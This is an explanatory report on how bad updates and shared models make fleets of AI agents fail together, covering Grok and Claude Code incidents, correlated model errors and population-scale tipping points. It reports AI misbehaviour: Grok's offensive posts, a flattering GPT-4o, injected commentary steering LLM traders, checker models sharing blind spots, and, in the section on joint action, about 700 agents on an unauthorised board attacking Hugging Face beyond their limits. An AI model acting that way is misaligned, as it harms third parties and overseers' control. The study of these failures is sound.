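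According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed the system prompt, not the model, and called the failure an isolated incident. The explanation is plausible but rests on xAI's own experiments. Musk had announced another update to Grok a few days earlier, so the old instructions were not the only recent change. The failure was also less isolated than xAI suggested, since staff had twice before that year changed Grok's instructions in ways the company later disowned. Users of X spotted the problem first both times.

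After the July failure, xAI removed the old code and said it would publish the new prompt. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders see when the instructions change, but they would still have to predict what a new line will do.

### Three changes to a coding agent

Claude Code deteriorated again in the spring of 2026, for different reasons. This time the faults were in the agent software, and developers who used Claude models directly, through Anthropic's programming interface, were unaffected. The changes also reached the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit with which other companies build agents, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes all three:

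- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed only a slight loss of quality. It explained the change in the product, and anyone could switch back, but most people kept the new default. It reversed the change on 7 April after complaints.
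- On 26 March it released a change meant to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. A bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later step, so the agent carried on with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
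- On 16 April, with the release of the Opus 4.7 model, it added an instruction that limited the agent to 25 words between actions and about 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Together with other changes to the prompt, this made the agent's code worse. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the deletion bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were using different builds of Claude Code from the public one, so their use did not fully test the version customers had. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

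The word limit had also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. Small drops take many tasks to detect. If an agent completes 70 percent of its tasks and a change lowers this to 67 percent, engineers need about 5,200 tasks with each version to be reasonably sure of seeing the difference. A programmer who gives the agent 20 tasks a day would need 260 working days to run that many with each version.

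As in 2025, the three changes affected different people at different times, and the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. This time Anthropic could immediately rule out the serving software, which narrowed the search, but the default setting stayed in place for 34 days and the deletion bug for 15 days.

### The errors of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all stopped working for many people. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that individual outages are common but that all three rarely fail together. Affected users noticed the loss of service immediately, and no company reported that its model had begun to behave differently.

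Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives each company's explanation. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time. It fixed the error at about 8:17 but later recorded another period of errors. Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure problem, which ended at 9:16. SpaceXAI, which now develops Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that Grok's outage began at 6:30 a.m. and lasted three and a half hours. SpaceXAI apologised to its partners but did not name them or explain what had gone wrong in Memphis.

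It is doubtful that Google's Gemini was a fourth. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* records some complaints from Gemini users, but Google never confirmed a general outage. Its developer site reported only a problem with newly created access keys, and Protos' *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* found no Gemini problem on Google's status page that day. The Romanian news site Gândul cites Downdetector peaks of nearly 38,000 reports in the United States for ChatGPT and about 435 for Gemini.

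The disruptions to Claude and Grok could well have had a common cause. According to *Colossus 1* (2026), a data centre profile by the research group Epoch AI, SpaceXAI owns the chips in that Memphis building, and Anthropic agreed in May to use all of the building's capacity. A failure there could have disrupted Claude while SpaceXAI's own systems were down. But Anthropic did not say where its problem was, and Xinhua found no public confirmation of a shared cause. The case is weaker for OpenAI, whose errors began more than an hour after Grok's. OpenAI attributed them to a fault of its own, which it fixed while Grok was still down.

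The failures that day still matter to anyone who keeps a second provider as a backup, because models from competing companies can run on chips in the same building. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, blamed its own problems on the failures of Grok and Claude.

### Why a worse agent raises no alarm

Software that monitors a service usually counts errors and measures delays. On 25 July 2026 an incompatible configuration update disrupted logins and other functions at OpenAI (2026). Users received errors, and the company ended both periods of disruption within three hours of the first error. Error counts would not include a fluent wrong answer. Badagi and colleagues at the consultancy Thoughtworks also stress this danger. Thoughtworks advises companies on this sort of testing and has an interest in the warning, but the cases above support it.

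| Change | What changed | What raised the alarm | Time until the company had undone it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The model | Feedback from users and early usage | About 5 days |
| Grok, July 2025 | The instructions | Offensive public posts | 16 hours |
| Claude routing, August 2025 | The serving software | Complaints from users | 30 days until the fix, 44 until it reached every platform |
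| Claude Code effort setting, March 2026 | The agent software | Complaints from users | 34 days |
| Claude Code deletion bug, March 2026 | The agent software | Complaints from users | 15 days |
| Claude Code word limit, April 2026 | The instructions | A broader set of tests | 4 days |

How long each change lasted depended largely on how easily one person could recognise the fault. A reply that praises Hitler is plainly wrong, and everyone on X could read it. A single flattering answer looks friendly, and a single piece of mediocre code looks like normal variation in the agent's work, so these faults become clear only when somebody compares many outputs. The word limit lasted only four days because Anthropic was already investigating complaints about the other two changes.

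Complaints are also a poor measure of a fault. They depend on how many people use the product, how much they expect of it and whether they think anyone will listen, and a few loud users can make a normal week look like a crisis. Complaints are even less reliable for agents, because fewer people see the work. Programmers read at least some of the code an agent writes, but if an agent files expense claims overnight and starts putting one receipt in fifty in the wrong category, nobody may check until the accounts are due.

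Operators can build their own measure of an agent's behaviour. Stella Laurenzo, a user of Claude Code, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool uses. According to InfoQ, she found that the agent had shifted from studying a problem first to editing files straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms match closely. Her method needed only records of what the agent had done, not access to the model. Those records must include some from before the change, so an operator who starts keeping them after the first complaint has nothing to compare them with.

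Badagi and colleagues recommend running a fixed set of test tasks continuously, not only when the operator releases something, because the provider may change the model on any day. These tests detect only the kinds of failure they cover. In April 2025, OpenAI had tests for mathematics, coding and personality, and a model that flattered users passed them all.

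## Do identical agents fail together, or do their errors average out?

The CrowdStrike file crashed almost every Windows computer that read it, but a bad update may affect AI agents less uniformly. Two copies of a language model rarely get the same input, since one may be filing receipts while the other writes code. Even with the same input they may answer differently, because the serving software chooses each next word partly at random. A bad update might therefore make agents fail at different times and in different ways, rather than together as the Windows computers did on 19 July 2024.

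The errors of identical agents only partly average out. Suppose one million agents each complete one task a day, and 1 percent of the tasks go wrong. That makes 10,000 failures a day, give or take 100. If a bad update raises the failure rate to 3 percent, the daily total jumps to 30,000, give or take 170, as soon as the update arrives. Most agents still do their work correctly, and chance still decides which ones fail on a given day, but the extra 20,000 failures don't average out.

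Errors can cancel out only if they point in opposite directions. If agents estimate how much milk a chain of shops will sell, and half guess too high and half too low, the total order may be about right. If every agent guesses too high, the chain orders too much and milk spoils. Other errors, such as putting receipts in the wrong category, don't cancel. So it matters how much of their error the agents share, and whether the shared part points one way.

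### Why a shared shock does not shrink

Nagaraj and Lee, the economists who treat a bad update as a shock to a whole fleet, put the shared part and the individual part in one equation. In a given period, agent k does an amount of harm

Lₖ = aₖJ + ξₖ

J is the common shock. It equals M, the size of the shock, with probability p, and otherwise it is zero. The number aₖ measures how strongly the shock reaches agent k. The last term, ξₖ, is the harm from that agent's own mistakes, which are independent of the other agents' mistakes and of the shock. The average harm per agent in a fleet of K agents then follows in four steps:

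1. Add up the harm from all K agents and divide by K. The result is āJ + ξ̄, where the bars mean averages over the fleet.
2. As the fleet grows, ξ̄ settles at its long-run average, μ, just as the crash rate does in a fleet of independent machines.
3. The term āJ doesn't shrink, because each new agent brings its own share of the same J. Adding agents increases the total harm from the shock as fast as it increases K.
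4. In a very large fleet, the average harm is therefore μ in an ordinary period and āM + μ in a period with a shock.

Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst 5 percent of periods. In their example, the shock size M is 1, the chance of a shock p is 3 percent per period, the average harm without a shock μ is 0.15, and every agent feels the full shock on average. The worst five of 100 periods then include three with a shock and two without, so the expected shortfall is (3 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.15) / 5 = 0.75. The average harm over all periods is only 0.18. Without shocks, the expected shortfall would be about 0.60 for a single agent, given the distribution of mistakes they use, and about 0.16 for a fleet of 2,048. With shocks, their simulation of 2,048 agents gave 0.752.

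Suppose an update harms only one agent in five because the agents sample randomly and receive different inputs. Then ā is 0.2, and the expected shortfall falls from 0.75 to 0.27. The shock is smaller, but adding agents still can't reduce it further.

The numbers are illustrative, and the equation assumes that one event can reach many agents at once, which is the main point at issue. Experiments with language models are better evidence of how similarly the agents would behave after such an event.

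### How alike are copies of one model?

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 16 language models 12 simple open questions, such as naming a city, a color or a flower. Each model answered every question 50 times, with no memory shared between attempts. They also recruited 301 people. One group only had to give a valid answer, another earned a reward for matching an unknown partner's answer, and a third earned one for giving a different answer. The table shows how often two independent players gave the same answer.

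| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Random sampling therefore made the copies' answers differ much less than the objection implies, though the effect varied widely between models. When any answer would do, two copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed 92 percent of the time, while two copies of the smallest DeepSeek model agreed 27 percent of the time. When the Gemma copies were supposed to give different answers, they still agreed 93 percent of the time.

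Operators can make agents more random by raising the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. When Ballestero and colleagues raised it to the highest level each model allowed, agreement fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. They also gave the models different personas, with ages and occupations copied from the human players, but the models still differed from one another much less than people did. Having a model list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random worked better, with two copies agreeing only 12 percent of the time. The models could produce many other valid answers but seldom did so without this step.

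Naming the same city is harmless, and the copies in this experiment all got the same question. Agents in real use get different tasks, which should make their behavior vary more. The results are mainly evidence against the idea that sampling alone makes copies independent.

### What happens when agents get the same bad information

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated stock market to test what happens when agents behave similarly and their actions add up. The market had one stock, whose true value started at 100, rose to 120 about a third of the way through and fell to 90 in the last third. In each run, traders that all used the same language model traded alongside simple programs that bought and sold at random.

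When the models had a reasonably accurate signal of the share's value, they agreed with one another and were right, and the price stayed closer to the true value when there were more of them.

Ross and colleagues then gave every trader eight pieces of commentary in every round. All eight claimed that the signal overstated the share's value by 25 to 30 percent and told traders to use a lower estimate. As the proportion of language-model traders grew, the price moved further from the true value. When every trader was a language model, the average error was five to seven times what it was with random traders alone. With neutral commentary, every order the models placed pushed the price the right way. With the misleading commentary, that fell to 68 percent of orders for Google's Gemini, 54 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 percent, worse than chance, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

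This experiment shows how much damage agents can do when they make the same mistake at once, but it gives little evidence of how often they would. Every agent received the same misleading commentary, which included an instruction that an obedient agent would follow. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that this made the errors fully correlated. They also ran each condition only three times and did not test whether the damage grows with the number of traders. The experiment still fairly represents a bad line in a shared system prompt, which also reaches every agent in the same words.

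In a separate test, Ross and colleagues looked for similarities between different models. They had seven models respond to 64 market situations and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and value explained. The variance of what remained was 0.021 for a typical single model. Averaging eight independent models would cut this to about 0.003. Because the models' responses were correlated, averaging eight would cut it only to about 0.011, and even an unlimited number could not bring it below 0.010.

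### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using models from several companies makes a fleet less uniform, but this protects against a mistake only if the other models don't make the same one.

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On the smaller leaderboard this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if models picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, where most questions had more options, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

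Errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same basic design, but also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Company names can also be a poor guide to which models make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

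Later work with narrower tests found even more overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right on about 98 percent of questions.

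*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall in exact proportion. With errors this correlated, averaging the three forecasts reduces the error variance by only about 15 percent. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation for human forecasters, and at 0.2, averaging three forecasts would reduce the variance by about 53 percent.

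These comparisons probably make the models look more alike than they are. A wrong option on a test can tempt people as well as models, and a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. The human figure also comes from earlier research on other questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a better baseline, estimating how tempting each wrong answer is from the other models in the study and then checking whether a given pair agrees more often than that estimate predicts.

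Programs written by different agents also fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defense program without talking to one another. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independent programs would have. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models, five coding-agent systems and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed an initial screen of 200 cases. When these programs were run on one million random inputs, there were 429 inputs on which at least two failed, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the shared bugs came from a few parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous.

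Even so, voting helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs, and a group of three that took a majority vote failed on 131. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence that the method is worth using, and for most groups it was, since 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But the other 5,452 groups must have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a single program. Voting removed nearly all the failures unless two of the three programs had the same bug, in which case it didn't help. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs.

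### Would a mix of providers protect a fleet?

Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting how much any system depends on one foundation model. Ross and colleagues doubt that adding providers would help much. In their test, the average ability of two models predicted how similar their responses were, but whether they came from the same company did not. However, they had only 21 pairs of models, too few to rule out a modest effect. Kim and colleagues tested far more pairs and found that sharing a company raised the overlap by about two to seven percentage points on the leaderboards. Using models from different companies therefore seems to help a little, but much less than it would if the models failed independently.

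However, these studies measure mistakes that models make all the time, usually because they learned from similar material. A bad update introduces a new mistake, normally at one company. When an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flattering, Claude didn't change. A fleet split evenly between the two would have kept half its agents as they were, even if both models had always failed the same legal questions. Nagaraj and Lee have the better argument here, as long as the two providers are separate. Providers may share a data center, as the errors of September 2026 showed, and a product sold under one company's name may run on another's model.

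Suppose that, in Nagaraj and Lee's example, half the fleet moves to a second provider, and each provider has an independent 3 percent chance of a shock. The chance that the whole fleet fails together drops from 3 in 100 to 9 in 10,000, but the chance that at least half of it fails almost doubles, from 3 percent to about 5.9 percent. The expected shortfall falls only from 0.75 to 0.66. The split greatly helps an operator that can cope with losing half its agents, but an operator that needs all of them will have trouble more often.

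Companies also use one model to check another's work, and the standing similarities matter more in that case. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper without new experiments, Ghanem (2026) explains why this is easy to underestimate. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10 percent of tasks, and a checker misses 20 percent of mistakes. If the agent's and checker's failures were independent, 2 percent of tasks would end with an undetected mistake. But some tasks are hard for both. If a fifth of the tasks are hard, the agent might fail on 40 percent of those and the checker might miss 60 percent of the mistakes in them. If the corresponding rates on the easy tasks are 2.5 and 10 percent, the overall averages are still 10 and 20 percent, but 5 percent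 of tasks end with an undetected mistake.

Ghanem recommends measuring this by comparing how often the checker misses the agent's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from elsewhere. The fact that a different company made the checker is weak evidence of independence. A fixed rule can be much better within its narrow range. Software that compares the total on an expense claim with the total on the receipt doesn't share a language model's blind spots, but it can't tell whether the expense was for business.

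### Which agent failures resemble a crash?

The closest match to the CrowdStrike outage is an update that stops agents from working regardless of their task. The provider might change the format of the model's output so that an expense system rejects every claim, or tighten a safety filter so that it blocks every request of a certain type. Randomness in the model's wording makes little difference, and nearly every affected agent fails at the first attempt.

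Agents running the same model also share any change in its general habits, but there is no single moment when they fail. If an update makes the model more flattering or less thorough, most answers get slightly worse in the same direction.

The objection is strongest when an update makes occasional mistakes more common. The agents then fail at different times and on different tasks, so a million repairs don't pile up at once, and each owner sees what looks like ordinary bad luck. In the earlier example, though, the fleet still makes three times as many mistakes as before, and it keeps making them until somebody notices and reverses the update.

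Some faults appear only when many agents encounter the same event at the same time, such as a piece of market news or a new layout on a popular website. Until then the agents' errors may look independent, and an operator who measured their correlation during a month without such an event would find it reassuringly low.

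## Which agent failures appear only when most of the population has changed?

Agents that never interact can still fail together if the same event reaches them all. Other failures happen only because agents affect one another. A population-scale failure is one that does not occur, or that nobody can detect, until a large share of agents run the new version. More testing reliably helps with only one of the two kinds of failure this term covers.

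Some failures are rare in each agent. If an update makes an agent pay an invoice twice in one task out of a million, a small canary will probably miss it. Engineers can find this fault by running more tests or waiting longer, because an agent in the canary fails at the same rate as an agent in the full fleet.

Other failures appear only when enough agents share the new behaviour. This is called interference, which means that the result for one agent depends on which version the others run. Suppose an update changes how purchasing agents negotiate, and two updated agents get stuck in 1 out of every 500 negotiations, while an updated agent and an old one never do. Or suppose the agents share a tool that runs at 60 percent of its capacity, and the new version calls it twice as often. The load rises to only 66 percent when 10 percent of the agents have changed, but it reaches 100 percent when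 two-thirds have, and the tool then fails for old and new versions alike.

The table shows these examples for a fleet of one million agents. Each agent negotiates once a day with another agent picked at random, which makes 500,000 negotiations a day.

| Share of agents on the new version | Fault inside single agents (1 in 1,000 updated agents a day) | Fault between two updated agents | Overload of the shared tool |
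|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 cases a day | 1 case in 10 days | No |
| 10% | 100 cases a day | 10 cases a day | No |
| 50% | 500 cases a day | 250 cases a day | No |
| 100% | 1,000 cases a day | 1,000 cases a day | Yes, for every agent |

Once the whole fleet has changed, the first two faults are equally common. But the negotiation fault is only one-hundredth as common in the 1 percent canary, so even an engineer who measured it perfectly there would underestimate its rate in the full fleet. Running the canary longer would not correct the error.

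The best evidence for failures between agents comes from a power cut, a change in how petrol stations set prices, a set of cybersecurity tests and a series of laboratory games. None of these began with a faulty update to a fleet of AI agents, but they show mechanisms that such an update could set off.

### A surge of requests for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the outage affected nearly a third of the city. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes asks for remote confirmation before it moves.

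On the day of the San Francisco power outage, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but they sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing.

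A backlog can form quite suddenly. Suppose a support team can answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 requests a minute, most get an answer almost at once. If requests rise by two-thirds, to 150 a minute, the queue grows by 50 every minute. After an hour it contains 3,000 requests, and a new one waits half an hour.

Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school. Staff may then have to move one car before they can free another, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as independent.

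Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. No update caused the backlog; the rule had stayed the same while the company's operations grew, and this outage affected far more junctions at once.

A test of one car would have shown a cautious car that received a prompt answer. But it could also have measured how often one car requests help at a dark junction. Engineers could then have multiplied that rate by the number of cars and compared the total with what the support team could handle. For failures of this type, engineers can learn much by measuring one agent and scaling up the result.

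It is unclear how much of the congestion the cars caused. Waymo mainly blames the dark traffic lights, and it has an interest in doing so. Its account doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays.

Waymo's fix was itself a fleet-wide update, which gives the cars more information about power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The fix is reasonable, but if the new behaviour has a flaw that matters only when hundreds of cars use it in one blacked-out city, that flaw may not appear until the next large power cut.

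### Prices that rose only when every station changed

Germany requires petrol stations to report every price change, so economists have an unusually complete record of that market. Around 2017, software that sets a station's prices automatically became widely available there. It learns from past sales and rivals' prices which choices earn the most. These were separate programs reacting to one another's public prices, though they were not language models.

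Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used prices from all German fuel stations between January 2016 and December 2018. They had no list of which stations had bought pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 30 percent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in mid-2017.

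Stations that adopt new software may also have better managers, who could raise profits without it. To reduce this problem, the economists predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can make adoption cheaper for its stations, and its decision to do so shouldn't depend on any one station's manager.

Margins, the gap between the retail and the wholesale price, did not change significantly at stations with no rival in their postcode area. In areas with two stations, the average margin did not change if only one adopted, but if both did, it rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 percent, compared with areas where neither did.

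The journal version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, extends the result to areas with three stations, where margins again rose only if all three adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise the figures from the economists' revised method. The economists used four habits instead of three to identify adopters, which reduced the share of adopters to about 20 percent and raised the average effect of adoption from about 9 percent to about 15. The average therefore depends a good deal on how one identifies adopters. The contrast between partial and complete adoption remained after the revision, with margins rising almost 40 percent where every station had adopted.

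The likely mechanism requires both stations to use pricing programs. After both adopted them, each was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that undercuts its neighbour then gains almost nothing, because the neighbour matches the lower price before many drivers notice. Undercutting became rarer. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs, which fits the idea that the programs gradually learned to respond this way.

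A trial of the software at one station in a two-station town would therefore probably have found nothing wrong. Whoever ran the trial would also have had little reason to look, since higher margins benefit stations and hurt drivers. A wider trial would have helped little unless it was very large. If 10 percent of stations had adopted the software at random, exactly one station would have had it in 18 percent of two-station areas, and both would have had it in only 1 percent. Someone would also have had to watch the areas where both stations had it for a year.

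Stations adopted the software at different times, not through one vendor's fleet-wide update, and nobody outside the industry knows whether neighbouring stations used the same product. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to find out, because rivals with the same software could in effect be coordinating through its supplier. If neighbouring stations used different products, agents from several companies can produce a population-scale failure without sharing any code.

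The explanation is also less certain than the price rise. Assad and colleagues know of no direct evidence that any of the software companies or petrol brands behaved anticompetitively, and they mention a rival theory that pricing programs reach high prices by making correlated mistakes as they learn. The quick matching of price cuts fits better with programs learning to avoid competition, but the economists saw only the prices, not the programs that set them.

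### Joint action by about 700 agents

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

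If each agent had had an independent 1 percent chance of joining, about 12 would have joined, give or take 3. Since 700 joined, either each agent was already very likely to act this way or something linked their behaviour.

That link need not have been the message board. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, points out that agents can behave alike without communicating if they share a model, an environment or a difficult task. His reading of developers' published figures supports the role of difficult tasks. Agents coordinated outside their permitted limits about 47 times as often on tasks that were never solved as on tasks that were solved. Agents stuck on the same kind of task could well have gone outside their limits separately, in which case much of the group's behaviour would be a correlated error that needed no interaction.

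But the board could have mattered a great deal, because it let the agents share what they found. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of making a discovery. The chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent. If the agents cannot communicate, only the one or two that made the discovery can use it. A shared board makes it available to all 1,200, so a rare event in one agent can change how the whole group behaves.

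To measure this effect, Bouke proposes comparing a group of agents that can share findings with an equal number that cannot, giving both groups the same total number of attempts. If the sharing group went outside its limits more often, the excess would come from the interaction. An incident has no such comparison group, so the figures of 1,200 and 700 show how many agents were involved but not how many would have done the same without contact with other agents.

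Gusev and Bernal Neira do not describe any update as the trigger. Testing one agent might have given a useful warning by showing that it tended to go beyond its instructions when a task seemed impossible. Testers could also give a lone agent prepared messages from imaginary colleagues and see whether it joins in. Neither test would show how a group of 1,200 agents divides up work, or whether a few agents can draw in the rest.

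### Groups of agents that switch at a tipping point

Conventions offer the clearest evidence because researchers can create them in a laboratory and vary one thing at a time. A convention is an arbitrary habit that works because everyone shares it, such as driving on the left. Groups of AI agents may need many conventions, such as how to label a file or which date format to use.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, built groups of 24 to 200 agents, with every agent in a group running on the same language model. *Science Advances* published the work in 2025. The game works as follows:

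1. The program picks two agents at random and asks each to choose a name from a short list of letters.
2. If they choose the same letter, each gains 100 points. If not, each loses 50.
3. Each agent remembers its last few rounds, usually five, including its partner's choices.
4. The program picks another pair, and the game continues.

The agents' instructions did not mention that they belonged to a group, but every group settled on a single letter, which took about 15 rounds for most models.

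The researchers then tried to overturn a settled convention. They started with a group in which everyone used the same letter, either Q or M, and added agents that always chose the other. The whole group switched once the number of these committed agents reached a threshold, which the table gives. Below it, the group ended up in a mixed state. The groups tended to favour M.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to switch the group from Q to M | Committed agents needed to switch the group from M to Q |
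|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

These percentages are rough because one agent is about 4 percent of a group of 24 and the Llama 3 figures come from only three runs each. But the models differ by more than this imprecision can explain, so no single figure, such as the 25 percent that an earlier experiment found for people, applies to language models in general.

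Larger groups do not remove the differences. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, tested four other models on conventions such as names for emotions and found that the required share settles at a fixed value once a group is large enough. For one pair of names, in groups running on a DeepSeek model, 3 percent of the agents could move everyone to the second name, while moving them back took more than 63 percent. A committed minority could sometimes succeed with fewer agents by first moving the group to a third name, but fewer than 10 percent of the routes through one intermediate name took less total effort than the direct route.

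#### What a test of one agent would have shown

All 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M when choosing between Q and M. Testing one agent at a time would probably not have predicted this, because Llama 3.1 chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 first moves, which is consistent with having no preference.

The preference for M appeared only after an agent had played a couple of rounds. When an agent had chosen M while its partner chose Q, and then Q while its next partner chose M, it chose M in the third round 85 percent of the time. With M and Q swapped in that history, an agent with no preference would choose Q equally often, but the agents did so only 45 percent of the time. The preference builds up because agents that have already moved towards M make their next partners more likely to choose it.

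A more thorough test of one agent can find the tilt. With two letters and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have only 4⁵ = 1,024 histories, because each round has four possible outcomes. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) measured how a model responds to every possible history, then used those measurements to simulate groups. The simulations closely matched games played with the real models, so a group's behavior can sometimes be predicted from its members. The method works here because there are few histories to test, whereas an agent that reads emails and browses the web has far too many.

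Testing a small group of agents may not show how a larger one will behave. Llama agents preferred one word of a certain pair when alone or in groups of up to five, but groups of six or more moved towards the other word. For another model and pair of words, group size affected the outcome until it reached about 10,000 agents, so a test of 24 agents would not have reliably predicted what a much larger group would do.

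#### Are these results about groups, or about training data?

Barrie and Törnberg criticised the 2024 experiments, arguing that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce a known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli respond in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models, when asked, all thought they were playing against one partner, so they could hardly have been reproducing a known result about groups. They add that a model following a memorised script would have kept to the settled letter, whereas the groups abandoned it once there were enough committed agents.

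The reply is convincing on the second point, but the dispute matters less for updates, because agents that learned from textbooks how to follow a majority can still switch when the majority changes. The study's design has more serious limits. The committed agents followed a fixed rule and never gave way, while updated agents in a real fleet would adjust to their partners and might return to the old habit. The agents also met at random and had only to pick a name, with only points at stake.

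#### Could an update tip a group?

The experiments did not include an update, but two of the models allow a rough comparison. Groups of Llama 3 agents that had settled on Q stayed there if nobody interfered. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started on Q immediately moved to M, even with no committed agents. If a company replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 in every agent of a group that had settled on Q, the shared convention would probably change even if nobody changed an instruction. A first-move test would not have predicted this, because Llama 3.1 showed no preference on its first move.

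This is an inference from separate experiments, which also used different group sizes and memory lengths. None of them involved upgrading a running group or mixing the two versions, so they do not show how many agents would have to change before the convention changed. If the threshold for a given pair of versions was as low as 2 percent, even a small canary could change the behaviour of agents that had not received the update. If it was 42 percent, the early rings of a staged rollout would look normal and the convention would change near the middle of the rollout.

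*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) offers related evidence from a different game, in which agents repeatedly decide whether to cooperate with their neighbours in a network. Groups running on different model families cooperated to very different degrees. Altered variants of related checkpoints (saved versions of a model) could also make groups behave in systematically different ways. An ordinary update replaces one version of a model with a related one, so it could plausibly change how well a group of agents cooperates. It is still unknown how much of the group would have to be updated before that happened.

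## Can a staged rollout catch failures of this kind?

A staged rollout can catch a population-scale failure only if one of its stages reproduces the conditions that cause the failure. An ordinary rollout rarely does this in its early stages, because the company updates a few agents at random, scattered among agents on the old version.

Suppose an agent fails only when at least 20 percent of the agents it deals with run the new version. The company updates its fleet of one million agents in stages, first to 1 percent of the fleet, then 5, 25 and 100 percent.

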